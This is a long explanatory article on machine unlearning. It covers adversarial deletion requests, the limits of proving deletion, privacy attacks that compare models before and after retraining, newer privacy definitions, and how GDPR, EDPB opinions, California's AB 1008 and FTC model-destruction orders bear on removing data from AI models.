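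Cianfarani and Cohen study two ways that deletion requests can be non-random. People can coordinate, as when a guild of romance novelists votes to withdraw all its members' books. They can also respond to changes in the model. In one example, a company lets the public try a model before publishing its parameters. Bob sees that the model doesn't repeat his personal information, so he doesn't ask for deletion. The company then unlearns other people's data and publishes the resulting model, which does repeat Bob's information. A developer that tests a record only once can make the same mistake, because unlearning other data later can expose that record.

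To see how much it matters which pictures are deleted, Cianfarani and Cohen trained classifiers on 25,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, then deleted 9,000 of them in batches of 1,000, retraining after each batch. They chose the pictures in several ways, three of which used an estimate of each picture's Shapley value, the average amount it adds to accuracy across many possible training sets. Two of these three appear below, beside random deletion.

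| How they chose the 9,000 pictures | Final accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| At random | 83.2% |
| Most valuable first, estimated once at the start | 81.6% |
| Most valuable first, estimated again after each batch | 62.7% |

The number of deletions was the same each time, but re-estimating the values after each batch lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points more than random deletion did. The third Shapley strategy estimated each picture's value from a separate sample of pictures, as people who couldn't see one another's data might have to. It did less damage than random deletion, probably because its estimates were too noisy.

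When Cianfarani and Cohen deleted the pictures in the order estimated at the start, retraining lost more than 5 points of accuracy, but an approximate method called SCRUB did not appear to lose any. They suggest that some approximate methods may be more resistant to damaging requests. A developer might welcome that, but if the goal is to match retraining, it looks like a failure, because the model may still be benefiting from pictures it was supposed to forget. Some of the difference could also come from the extra training SCRUB gives the model.

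These experiments used one dataset and one type of network, and the requesters were trying to do as much damage as possible. They also measured accuracy, so they don't show that skipped records became easier to detect. When the researchers ordered requests by how easily an attack could identify each picture, the loss of accuracy was fairly close to that from random deletion. The experiments do show that results from random forget sets are a poor guide to what happens when a coordinated group requests deletion.

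Kleiman and colleagues' tests on whole classes come somewhat closer to that situation. Even when they skipped the low-influence pictures, accuracy on the removed class fell to 0%, as it would after retraining without the class. But a classifier can stop assigning a label and still retain traces of the pictures that had it.

### Finding the harmless examples takes work too

A developer has to establish that a record is harmless before skipping it. Kleiman and colleagues' slowest method of estimating influence took about 7 hours on one high-end processor for CIFAR-10 and about 42 hours for Yahoo Answers. The shortened runs in the table above saved at most 31 seconds on the CIFAR-10 forget set and 54 seconds on Yahoo Answers. At those rates, making up the time spent on estimation would take roughly 800 runs on CIFAR-10 and 2,800 on Yahoo Answers. The Lowest Gradients method avoids nearly all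 of this computation, but only if the developer recorded gradients during training.

Strong membership tests take even more computation. Carlini and colleagues' 200,000 small classifiers took about 1,000 hours of processor time, and Cianfarani and Cohen trained 500 reference models to run LiRA on their classifiers. For a frontier language model, training even a handful of full-size reference models would take more computation than the retraining the developer hoped to avoid.

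Running these tests after a deletion request is also awkward, because the developer has to keep using a person's data to decide whether it needs to stop using it. LiRA makes this worse, because some of its reference models have to train on the record. A developer could avoid the problem by scoring every record before any requests arrive, but it would then have to store a score for each person, and the scores would become less reliable as other people's data was deleted.

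### Inspecting a model cannot prove deletion

A developer may be unable to prove that a record had no influence, even when that is true. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) explain why in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. A network learns in steps, and at each step the training procedure adjusts the parameters by the average change computed from a small batch of examples. Two different batches can produce almost exactly the same change.

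Suppose a developer has logged the batch and the resulting parameters at every step of a training run, and Ana asks for her record to be deleted. For each step that used her record, the developer looks for a batch that leaves it out but produces nearly the same change in the parameters, and substitutes that batch in the log. The new log describes a training run that never used Ana's record but ended with exactly the same parameters. An auditor who recalculates each step will probably accept it, because different computers produce slightly different results, so the auditor has to allow for small errors. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

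They compare it to building a Lego castle with bricks borrowed from friends. If one friend wants a brick back and another has lent an identical brick that went unused, the builder could return the unused one and leave the castle standing, which may seem fair. But a builder who paints well could disguise any unused brick as the one in the castle, and nobody could tell by looking at the castle.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that it is a mistake to define unlearning by comparing parameters with those of a retrained model, since a developer could meet such a definition without changing anything. Their argument is convincing against a definition that only requires that training without Ana's record *could* have produced the model, but less so against the (ε, δ) definition, which depends on how *likely* a fixed training procedure is to produce it. A developer can reach the same parameters without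 her record by deliberately choosing batches, but randomly chosen batches might almost never produce them.

Their point about proof holds under either definition. A published model is one result of a random process, and the probabilities behind it can't be determined from that one result, just as one toss can't show whether a coin is fair. Suppose two developers start with the same model and leave it unchanged, one because careful tests found no influence and the other because it ignored the request. Their models are still identical, so an auditor can tell the two cases apart only by examining what the developers did.

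The evidence therefore has to be about the procedure. For instance, an outside auditor could confirm that the developer trained the model with differential privacy or ran the influence tests it describes. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, techniques that let an outsider check that a program ran as its operator says.

*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes definitions based on a retrained model as "generally not auditable". It replaces the comparison with a statistical independence condition on the model's outputs, which an auditor can test. The paper proves that a model that meets this condition and remains useful also satisfies an approximate form of retraining equivalence. Such a test could be enough for someone who cares only about what the model reveals. It would not show whether the company had acted on their request, because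 a model the company never changed could also pass.

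## Does exact retraining protect people's privacy?

Suppose a firm publishes the average salary of its five employees, which is 50,000. Maria asks the firm to delete her record, so it recalculates the average from the other four salaries and publishes 45,000. Five salaries averaging 50,000 add up to 250,000, and four averaging 45,000 add up to 180,000. Anyone who saw both figures can work out that Maria earned 70,000.

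The firm met the exact definition of unlearning, because the new average is the one it would have published if Maria had never been in the data. Nobody could work out her salary from either average alone, but the two together reveal it because the firm removed her data exactly and published the result.

### Working out what someone deleted

Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, studied attackers who can query a model before and after a deletion. They assumed that the developer retrains from scratch, and defined two kinds of attack:

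- In *deletion inference*, the attacker sees two records from the training set and queries the original model. The developer deletes one of the two at random and retrains. The attacker queries the new model and guesses which record has gone. A blind guess is right half the time.
- In *deletion reconstruction*, the attacker has no candidates and must produce the deleted record, or something close to it.

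Their main inference attack measures how much worse the new model predicts each record than the old one did, and guesses that the record with the larger drop was deleted. If predictions are scored only as right or wrong, the expected drop for a deleted record is its memorisation score. Deletion is therefore easiest to detect for the records whose predictions change most after retraining.

On two datasets of about 500 records each, one on house prices and one on diabetes, the attack was right 99.8% of the time against linear regression. Against a small neural network, it was right 80% and 72% of the time. Reconstruction worked best on simple language models that only count how often each three-word sequence appears. After the researchers deleted a random sentence from a collection of 42,068 and retrained, their attack recovered the whole sentence 97% of the time, because the counts had fallen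 for exactly the word sequences it contained. A spam filter that removes a message by subtracting it from its counts, as Cao and Yang proposed, would reveal the message's words in the same way.

These models are tiny, but the problem also appears in larger ones. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two language models on text from the MUSE benchmark. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the original models on the same text with a tenth of it deleted. Their attacker knows the first half of each deleted passage and tries to recover the second half word for word.

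| What the attacker can use | Phi-1.5: passages recovered | Llama 2 7B: passages recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model only | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Original model only | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Both models | 22.4% | 43.8% |

The retrained model revealed almost nothing by itself, which is good but limited evidence for retraining. But an attacker with both models recovered more than an attacker with only the original, and for Phi-1.5 more than twice as much. The attacker needs a copy of the old model or a record of the probabilities it gave. Old copies of open-weight models are easy to get because people routinely keep them.

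Chourasia and Shah (2023), in *Forget Unlearning*, exclude this kind of attack because it relies on information that the developer published before the deletion request, which they say a right to be forgotten does not cover. That seems fair for the 38.4% of passages that the attacker could already get from the original Llama model. It is less convincing for the other 5 percentage points, which the attacker gained only because the developer released a retrained model.

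The attack also makes it harder to prove deletion without compromising privacy. According to *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), a gap between the two models that is large enough to prove deletion is also large enough to reveal who was in the data. The paper proposes a method that makes the gap large in the parameters, where an auditor can check it, and masks it from ordinary users.

### When people react to what the model reveals

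Chourasia and Shah argue that exact retraining can expose a deleted record even to an attacker who sees only what the developer publishes after the deletion. This can happen because people often ask for deletion after seeing what a model reveals. In their simplest example, a developer publishes the sum of a few numbers, one per person. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion. Otherwise, everyone with a positive number does.

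| | If the middle person's number is −1 | If it is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | −2, −1, 2 | −2, 1, 2 |
| First published sum | −1 | 1 |
| Numbers deleted | −2 and −1 | 1 and 2 |
| Sum after deletion | 2 | −2 |

The middle person leaves in both cases. An attacker who knows how people react, but never saw the first sum or the requests, can still tell from the final sum whether that person's number was −1 or 1. Although the developer recalculated the sum exactly, the deleted number influenced who else left, so the remaining data encodes it.

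Something similar could happen with a real model. Suppose a published model reveals that a certain man's data was used in training, and many members of his ethnic group respond by withdrawing their own data. Later models will represent that group poorly, and someone who knows how the group tends to react could infer that he belonged to it.

Chourasia and Shah proved that even methods that match retraining exactly can fail badly to protect privacy under requests of this kind. In their construction, an attacker who sees a single model released after the tenth request can identify the record deleted by that request with a probability of more than 99%. This is a worst case, since the attacker designs the rule by which people make requests. Real people are less predictable, though what a model reveals plausibly affects their decisions. In one of the groups that Cianfarani and Cohen simulate, people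 want their data deleted because the current model predicts it correctly and confidently.

For these reasons, Chourasia and Shah call retraining equivalence *unsound*, meaning that a method can satisfy it and still reveal deleted records. They give another reason that applies to faster substitutes for retraining. Some of these, like Neel and colleagues' method, keep a private version of the model. If that version still contains traces of a deleted record, each published model can reveal a little about the record without exceeding the (ε, δ) limit, and someone who collects enough published models can eventually identify the record. Literal retraining avoids this problem because the developer keeps only the remaining data.

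They also call the standard *incomplete* because it rejects some methods that successfully delete data. In their example, a developer answers every deletion request by publishing the same untrained model. The model is useless, but it can't reveal anything about anyone. It fails the standard only because it doesn't resemble a retrained model.

### A definition that doesn't mention retraining

Their alternative asks only whether the published model could have come from a process that never used the deleted record. For every way in which people might make requests, there must be some random procedure π such that

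R_q(model after deletion ‖ π(original data with another record in place of the deleted one)) ≤ ε

R_q is the Rényi divergence, which, like the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. The number q > 1 sets how much weight the measure gives to outcomes that are much more likely under the first distribution. π can be any procedure that sees neither the deleted record nor any requests that the record influenced. The developer must also publish its models in full and keep no hidden files that could carry traces of deleted data.

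The untrained model passes because π can output the same model. The sum in the table fails because no procedure can produce the right final sum without knowing whether the middle number was −1 or 1. Retraining also passes if people make their requests without regard to the model, because π can be retraining itself. In that case, retraining protects the deleted person against an attacker who sees only later models.

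Chourasia and Shah proved that when deletion requests depend on earlier models, a developer cannot protect the people whose data is deleted without also protecting the people whose data remains. A model can influence requests only through what it reveals about the data, so if it reveals little about each current record, the requests can carry little information about those records. For example, suppose a method has a deletion guarantee of ε = 0.1 for requests that don't depend on the model, and each model it publishes also satisfies Rényi differential privacy with ε = 0.1 for the remaining people. Under their theorem, the deletion guarantee against people who have seen five earlier models is then 0.1 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.6.

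They also describe a method that meets these conditions. After each deletion request, it continues training the current model on the remaining data, adding random noise at every step. The noise protects the people whose data remains and also gradually erases traces of the deleted data.

### Deletions can expose people who stay

A deletion can also harm someone who never asked for one. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, illustrate this with the median, the middle value in an ordered list. Suppose five employees earn 30,000, 40,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 70,000, and the firm publishes the median, 50,000. The best-paid employee then asks for deletion. Four salaries remain, and the firm follows the convention of publishing the lower of the two middle ones, 40,000. The employee who asked for deletion has learned a colleague's exact salary.

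Publishing an exact median always reveals somebody's salary, so one could object that the firm was careless to publish it at all. Cohen, Kohen and colleagues concede this and prove a stronger result that avoids the objection. They construct a task that a developer can perform accurately once with strong differential privacy. If the developer has to perform it accurately again after each deletion, as with retraining, an attacker who controls very few of the records can reconstruct almost the entire dataset by deleting those records one at a time. The number of records the attacker needs can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows.

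In this task, the data contains ordinary records and blank markers, and the number of markers determines which batch of statistical questions the developer must answer about the ordinary records. If the developer adds a little noise to the answers, a single batch reveals almost nothing about anyone. But an attacker who owns the markers can keep deleting them to make the developer answer one batch after another. Together, the answers to all the batches are enough to rebuild the data.

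Nobody would set up such a task in practice, and the theorem shows only that severe privacy failures are possible under retraining equivalence, not that they are common. The researchers give one example that is more ordinary, using k-means clustering, the method for which Ginart and colleagues designed exact deletion. In simulations with points on a line, an attacker deleted its own points and watched the cluster centres move. Occasionally, exactly one other point switched clusters, and the attacker could calculate its value.

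Experiments with trained models also point to a risk for people whose data stays in the training set, beyond the onion effect that Carlini and colleagues found. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that someone who requests a deletion and can query both the old and the new model gains a significant advantage in inferring whose data remains. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that leakage can affect the retained data as a whole, not only particular examples.

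Cohen, Kohen and colleagues propose a definition that protects the people whose records remain. A method is *undeleted-safe* for k deletions if some simulator, given only the first published result and the k deleted records in order, can imitate the whole sequence of results that the method publishes. An attacker who watches every update then learns nothing about the remaining people that they couldn't have worked out from the first result and the deleted records.

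Maria's firm passes this test when it publishes the average. Anyone who knows that the five salaries averaged 50,000 and that the deleted one was 70,000 can calculate the new average, so publishing it reveals nothing more about her colleagues. Publishing the median instead would fail the test, because the old median and the deleted salary don't determine the new median.

The researchers deliberately chose a definition that doesn't protect Maria. They say she should be free to make an informed decision to delete her data even if that exposes it. This principle is reasonable, but few people who request deletion will have worked out what it could reveal.

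They criticize Chourasia and Shah's definition on two grounds. First, it lets π use the records of everyone who stays, which is hard to reconcile with protecting those people. Second, it applies to each release separately. A firm could publish a random number and later publish that number plus Maria's salary, with the total wrapping round to zero after a maximum, like a car's mileage counter, so that it looks random too. Each figure would satisfy the definition on its own, but subtracting the first from the second would reveal her salary.

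A deletion method can match retraining and still be undeleted-safe. Suppose a developer adds random noise to a sum once, publishes the result, and then subtracts each deleted value from it. Every published figure has the same distribution as a fresh noisy sum of the remaining data, and differential privacy protects the remaining people however many others leave. If the developer instead added fresh noise after each deletion, an attacker could delete their own records, correct for those known values and average the noise away. Both versions match retraining when each figure is checked separately, so that check can't be used to distinguish the safe version from the unsafe one.

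### Guesses based on similar people

Bogen and colleagues describe a privacy problem that would arise even if a developer never published the original model. The developer retrains without one person's records but keeps the records of similar people. A user then gives the retrained model that person's age, address and other public details, and the model infers something sensitive about the person's health.

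Suppose the remaining records show that 80% of retired miners in a certain town have lung disease. A model retrained on them will predict that a particular retired miner there probably has it, even if his deleted record showed healthy lungs or he never had a record in the data. This prediction therefore doesn't leak his record. In Chourasia and Shah's sum, changing the deleted number changed the final result, so the sum does leak a deleted record. Their definition correctly distinguishes the two cases.

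So it is hard to call the guess a failure of deletion. The miner may still have good reason to object, since an insurer could act on the guess even if it is wrong. But he would be objecting to what companies may infer about him and how they use it, and no method of removing his record can address that. Differential privacy wouldn't help either, because the model learned the pattern from his neighbours' records, not from his.

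Bogen and colleagues suggest that such inferences may be acceptable if everyone whose data supports them or appears in the prompt gave proper consent. Otherwise, a developer could block the model from giving such answers. If a company has stored the inference as a new entry about the miner, it can delete that entry like any other.

### Removing influence and keeping secrets

Defenders of retraining equivalence can reply that it is meant only to remove a record's influence from the model, and that a developer who also wants secrecy should add a guarantee designed for that. *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten* (Cohen, Smith and colleagues, 2022) develops this view of deletion most fully. It distinguishes control over personal data from confidentiality, both of which a person might want from deletion.

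*Deletion as confidentiality* requires that nobody else can tell whether Alice deleted her data or never supplied any. This suits private file storage but makes a public message board impossible, because other people must be able to read Alice's posts before she deletes them. The researchers propose *deletion as control*, which lets a company use her data freely until she asks it to stop. After that, her data may influence the company's files and behaviour only through effects it has already had on other people. For example, if Bob reposted Alice's message under his own name, the board may keep his copy.

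The test compares the real world with one in which Alice never took part but everyone else sent the company exactly the same messages. The company's internal state after the deletion must be about as likely in both. Exact retraining passes, even in the cases that worry Chourasia and Shah, because the messages kept the same include other people's deletion requests, which Alice's data has already influenced. Maria's firm passes too. She can no longer keep her salary secret, but she controls how the firm uses her salary information from now on.

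This is a good defence of retraining as a way to give people control, but it includes the concession that exact retraining isn't sufficient for privacy. Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, accept this distinction between control and privacy and build on it. They argue that retraining constrains what the outputs are but doesn't limit what they reveal, as a privacy guarantee must. They therefore set two requirements. Any two histories of updates that leave the same data must lead to the same distribution of later results. Adding or removing any single update must also barely change the distribution of the whole published sequence, which is differential privacy applied to all the releases together.

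Hiding one person's data makes published figures less accurate, and the salary example shows roughly how much. Suppose the firm adds independent random errors to both averages. An attacker estimates Maria's salary as five times the first average minus four times the second, which multiplies the typical error by about 6.4. To make that estimate wrong by about 50,000, the firm would need typical errors of about 7,800 in each average, which would make the figures nearly useless. With 5,000 employees, errors of about 7 would be enough. Hiding one person therefore takes much less error in a large dataset than in a small one. It also takes more error with every release, and Kaplan and colleagues note that even a simple running count needs more error as the number of updates grows.

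Requiring a differentially private method to also match retraining often adds little error. Kaplan and colleagues show this for sums, histograms and some forms of clustering. Counting distinct items is an exception. Private methods can do this accurately when items are only ever added, but a method that must also match retraining has a large worst-case error even then. For that task, the retraining requirement makes the published answers less accurate without better protecting anyone's data.

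## Do deletion laws require a model equivalent to a retrained one?

Developers would have to match a retrained model if the law required it, even if doing so does little for privacy. The main European and American rules don't mention that standard. They require companies to erase personal data or, in some cases, to destroy a model, but they don't specify how much of the data's influence on a model must be removed.

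### What Article 17 lets a person erase

Withdrawing consent is one of six grounds for erasure in Article 17 of the European Union's GDPR. A person can also demand erasure if the company no longer needs the data for its original purpose, processed it unlawfully, or has no overriding reason to continue processing it after the person objects. Unlawful processing and objection matter most for AI, because developers often train on personal data without asking for consent, relying instead on what the regulation calls a "legitimate interest".

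The right has exceptions for data that a company needs for freedom of expression, a legal obligation, public health or a legal claim. A company can also keep data for research or statistics if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. The right has no general exception for cost. The article mentions cost only where it separately requires a company that has published the data to take reasonable steps to tell others that the person wants it erased.

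A person can have "personal data concerning him or her" erased. That plainly covers a record in a training file, but it covers the model only if the parameters also contain personal data. In that case, the company has to erase the data there too, though the article doesn't explain what erasing means for a neural network. Bogen and colleagues note that machine learning researchers often assume the article covers trained models. They add that requiring a company to destroy a whole model at one person's request would probably be an extreme reading, since the model also learned from thousands of other people's data.

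### Do language models contain personal data?

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), makes the case that deletion laws don't require a model equivalent to a retrained one. A language model breaks the name "Mia Müller" into tokens such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", which also occur in many other words. Training adjusts the numerical relationships between tokens, so the model learns that "ller" often follows "Mü", but it has no entry for Mia Müller. HmbBfDI concludes that these relationships lack the targeted link to a person that the EU's highest court found in IP addresses and exam answers.

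On this view, erasure rights apply only to a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Mia could ask a company to erase an answer about her but not to change the model.

The argument from tokens is weak. An ordinary text file also stores a name as separate characters, and what matters is whether someone can recover the name along with facts about the person. HmbBfDI's argument about effort is better. The court counts someone as identifiable only if the means of identification are lawful and don't take disproportionate effort, and attacks that extract training data may fail both tests. But the effort depends on the model, the record and the attacker, so this argument can't easily support a rule for every language model.

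Five months later, European regulators rejected such a rule in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to make national regulators apply the GDPR consistently, issued the opinion at the Irish regulator's request. The EDPB considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even in a form only a machine can read. Some models clearly contain personal data, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it. Regulators have to judge other models case by case.

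Under the EDPB's test, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for every person in that data:

- Someone with direct access to the model extracts the person's data from it.
- Someone obtains the data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

Both likelihoods must be "insignificant", a term with no numerical threshold. Regulators must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on how unusual the records are, what else an attacker might know, how much time and money the attack would take, and how the technology is developing. A public model may need to withstand tougher tests than one that only employees can use. Passing a test against well-known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks.

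The two authorities disagree about membership inference. HmbBfDI disregards it because it reveals only that a record was probably in the training data, while the EDPB includes it among the attacks a company might test for.

The anonymity test doesn't compare the model with a retrained one, and the two standards can give different results. Suppose Ana asks a developer to erase her record. A model retrained without it could still fail the test, because it might reveal other people's data or a copy of Ana's record that the developer missed. A model trained on her record with strong differential privacy could pass. The test is closer to a requirement that any trace of a record be undetectable, but it applies to everyone in the training data at once. The EDPB did not decide whether a developer can satisfy Ana's request by showing that nobody can extract her data from a model that still reveals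 other people's.

The opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts. Not all German authorities have followed Hamburg. The federal regulator, BfDI (2025), stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word, and opened a public consultation on AI models.

### What European regulators can order

According to an EDPB opinion, a regulator can fine a developer that unlawfully trained a model on personal data, temporarily restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. In deciding whether an order is proportionate, the regulator may consider how the developer could remedy the violation, and the EDPB gives retraining as an example. A developer might therefore retrain to avoid losing the model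 altogether, but the opinion doesn't make a retrained model the test of compliance.

In the opinion, the EDPB presents unlearning mainly as an extra safeguard. A company could let people report that a model has repeated their data, then try to make the model unlearn it. It could also filter the model's outputs. These measures can help the company show that its legitimate interest outweighs the risks to people. The EDPB warns against confusing them with measures the GDPR already requires, so a company can't assume that they satisfy an erasure request.

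A developer may even be able to keep a model it trained unlawfully. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it and the unlawful training shouldn't affect its later use. Regulators could still act against the original training. When a different company deploys a model that isn't anonymous, the EDPB expects it to check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. HmbBfDI would hold only the original developer responsible.

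### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws. In one recital, reproduced in Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*, the Commission accepts that a model may sometimes retain personal data, which is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, so the argument over whether parameters fit it would continue.

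Their text would confirm that developers can rely on a legitimate interest to train and run AI. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German news report, companies would still have to weigh that interest against people's rights, and people could still object. In noyb's *AI* (2026), the campaigner Max Schrems argues that companies' interests would typically win. If he is right, objecting would become a weaker route to erasure, because Article 17 lets a company refuse when its reasons override the person's objection.

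The proposal would require a company to delete sensitive data, such as health records, if it finds that the data ended up in its training data by accident. If deletion is technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. LexBlog (2025) described the Commission's version as also combining removal from datasets with control of outputs.

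This would make output suppression a lawful fallback for one kind of data. The scope of this fallback would depend on what "technically impossible" means, since a developer with enough money can nearly always retrain. The EDPB's task force on ChatGPT was stricter in 2024, stating that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*.

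None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. In October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that the Parliament's political groups were still far apart.

### California counts what an AI system can output

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people require a business to delete personal information it collected from them. This right applies more clearly to a chatbot user's own messages than to text a developer scraped from the web, and the act excludes much publicly available information. A business normally has 45 days to respond, or 90 with an extension, and could hardly retrain a frontier model for each request in that time.

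While California was considering how the act should treat AI models, Bloomberg Tax reported that state legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan was dismayed by the Hamburg paper. Her bill, AB 1008, became law in September 2024 and took effect in January 2025. It specifies that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. California settled this question by statute, while European regulators still decide it case by case.

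The amendment doesn't explain how to delete information from a model or make clear whether an output filter is enough. A company could claim that a system with a reliable filter isn't capable of outputting the information, while a regulator could reply that the model inside the system still is. The company's claim would be much weaker for an open-weight model.

Bogen and colleagues report that California's privacy regulators also treat inferences about a consumer as personal information when a company uses them to build a profile. Retraining a model without the person's records wouldn't delete a profile the company has already stored.

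### When the FTC orders a company to destroy its models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It has used that power to make companies destroy models, a remedy lawyers call *algorithmic disgorgement*.

One of the earliest cases concerned Everalbum, whose app, Ever, stored people's photos and videos. In 2017 the company added a feature that used face recognition to group photos by the people in them. According to the FTC's complaint, Everalbum told users it wouldn't apply face recognition unless they switched it on. For most users it was on by default, and they couldn't switch it off until April 2019.

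Everalbum also took millions of faces from users' photos and combined them with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it used in services it sold to other businesses. It had promised to delete the photos and videos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them until at least October 2019.

Everalbum settled in 2021 without paying a fine. It agreed to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, and the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without users' express consent. It also had to delete any face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The FTC later obtained similar orders against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data, and against the pharmacy chain Rite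 Aid over face recognition.

The Everalbum order covered models that the company had developed even partly with users' biometric data. Under wording like this, an unlearned model might still be covered even if it were equivalent to a retrained one, because it would have been developed from a model trained on that data. Bogen and colleagues suggest that unlearning could in principle be a more precise alternative to destroying a whole model. Whether the FTC would accept it seems untested, and because these cases ended in settlements, they give little guidance on what a court would require.

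### Three aims that need different remedies

These rules have at least three aims: ending unlawful processing, preventing disclosure and removing the benefit of unlawful data. The table gives one interpretation of how far each technical result would serve these aims, assuming the company has also erased the original records.

| Legal aim | Matching a retrained model | Leaving no detectable trace | Suppressing outputs |
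|---|---|---|---|
| End unlawful processing | Probably enough | Arguable, undecided | Probably not enough |
| Prevent disclosure | Not always enough | Enough if the tests are strong | May be enough for a closed model |
| Remove the benefit of the data | Closest fit, though regulators may demand more | Not enough | Not enough |

Bogen and colleagues argue that suppressing outputs may not address a complaint that a company used someone's data without consent. Matching a retrained model probably would, but retraining leaves out only the records that the developer identifies for removal, and it can be unclear which records those should be. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's pictures should include family photos, or photos in which the person is in the background.

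The developer who finds no trace of a person's data and leaves the model unchanged can use the EDPB's argument that running a model doesn't process personal data if nobody can extract any from it. But that argument concerns a model that is anonymous for everyone in its training data, and no decision discussed here extends it to a single person's request.

The nearest precedent for preventing disclosure is a 2019 ruling on Google by the EU's Court of Justice. Google had to stop showing certain links to people in the EU who searched for a person's name, but didn't necessarily have to delete the underlying information. Google's measures had to prevent people from reaching the links, or at least "seriously discourage" them from trying. Bogen and colleagues think courts and regulators would probably judge suppression in AI systems similarly, by whether the company made a reasonable effort and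 how hard the information is to extract.

A filter that suppresses a person's information may need to keep a copy of it, so a company might retain data that the person asked it to erase. Retraining avoids this problem, though it doesn't guarantee secrecy either.

If the aim of deletion is to remove the benefit a company gained from unlawful data, it helps least to show that the data left no detectable trace in the model. Any one of Everalbum's millions of faces may have made no measurable difference to its models, but together they helped the company build a product. Retraining without them would remove what they added to the technology, including general skill at recognising people who never used the app. It would not take back the money or customers the company had already gained, though a regulator might pursue those separately.
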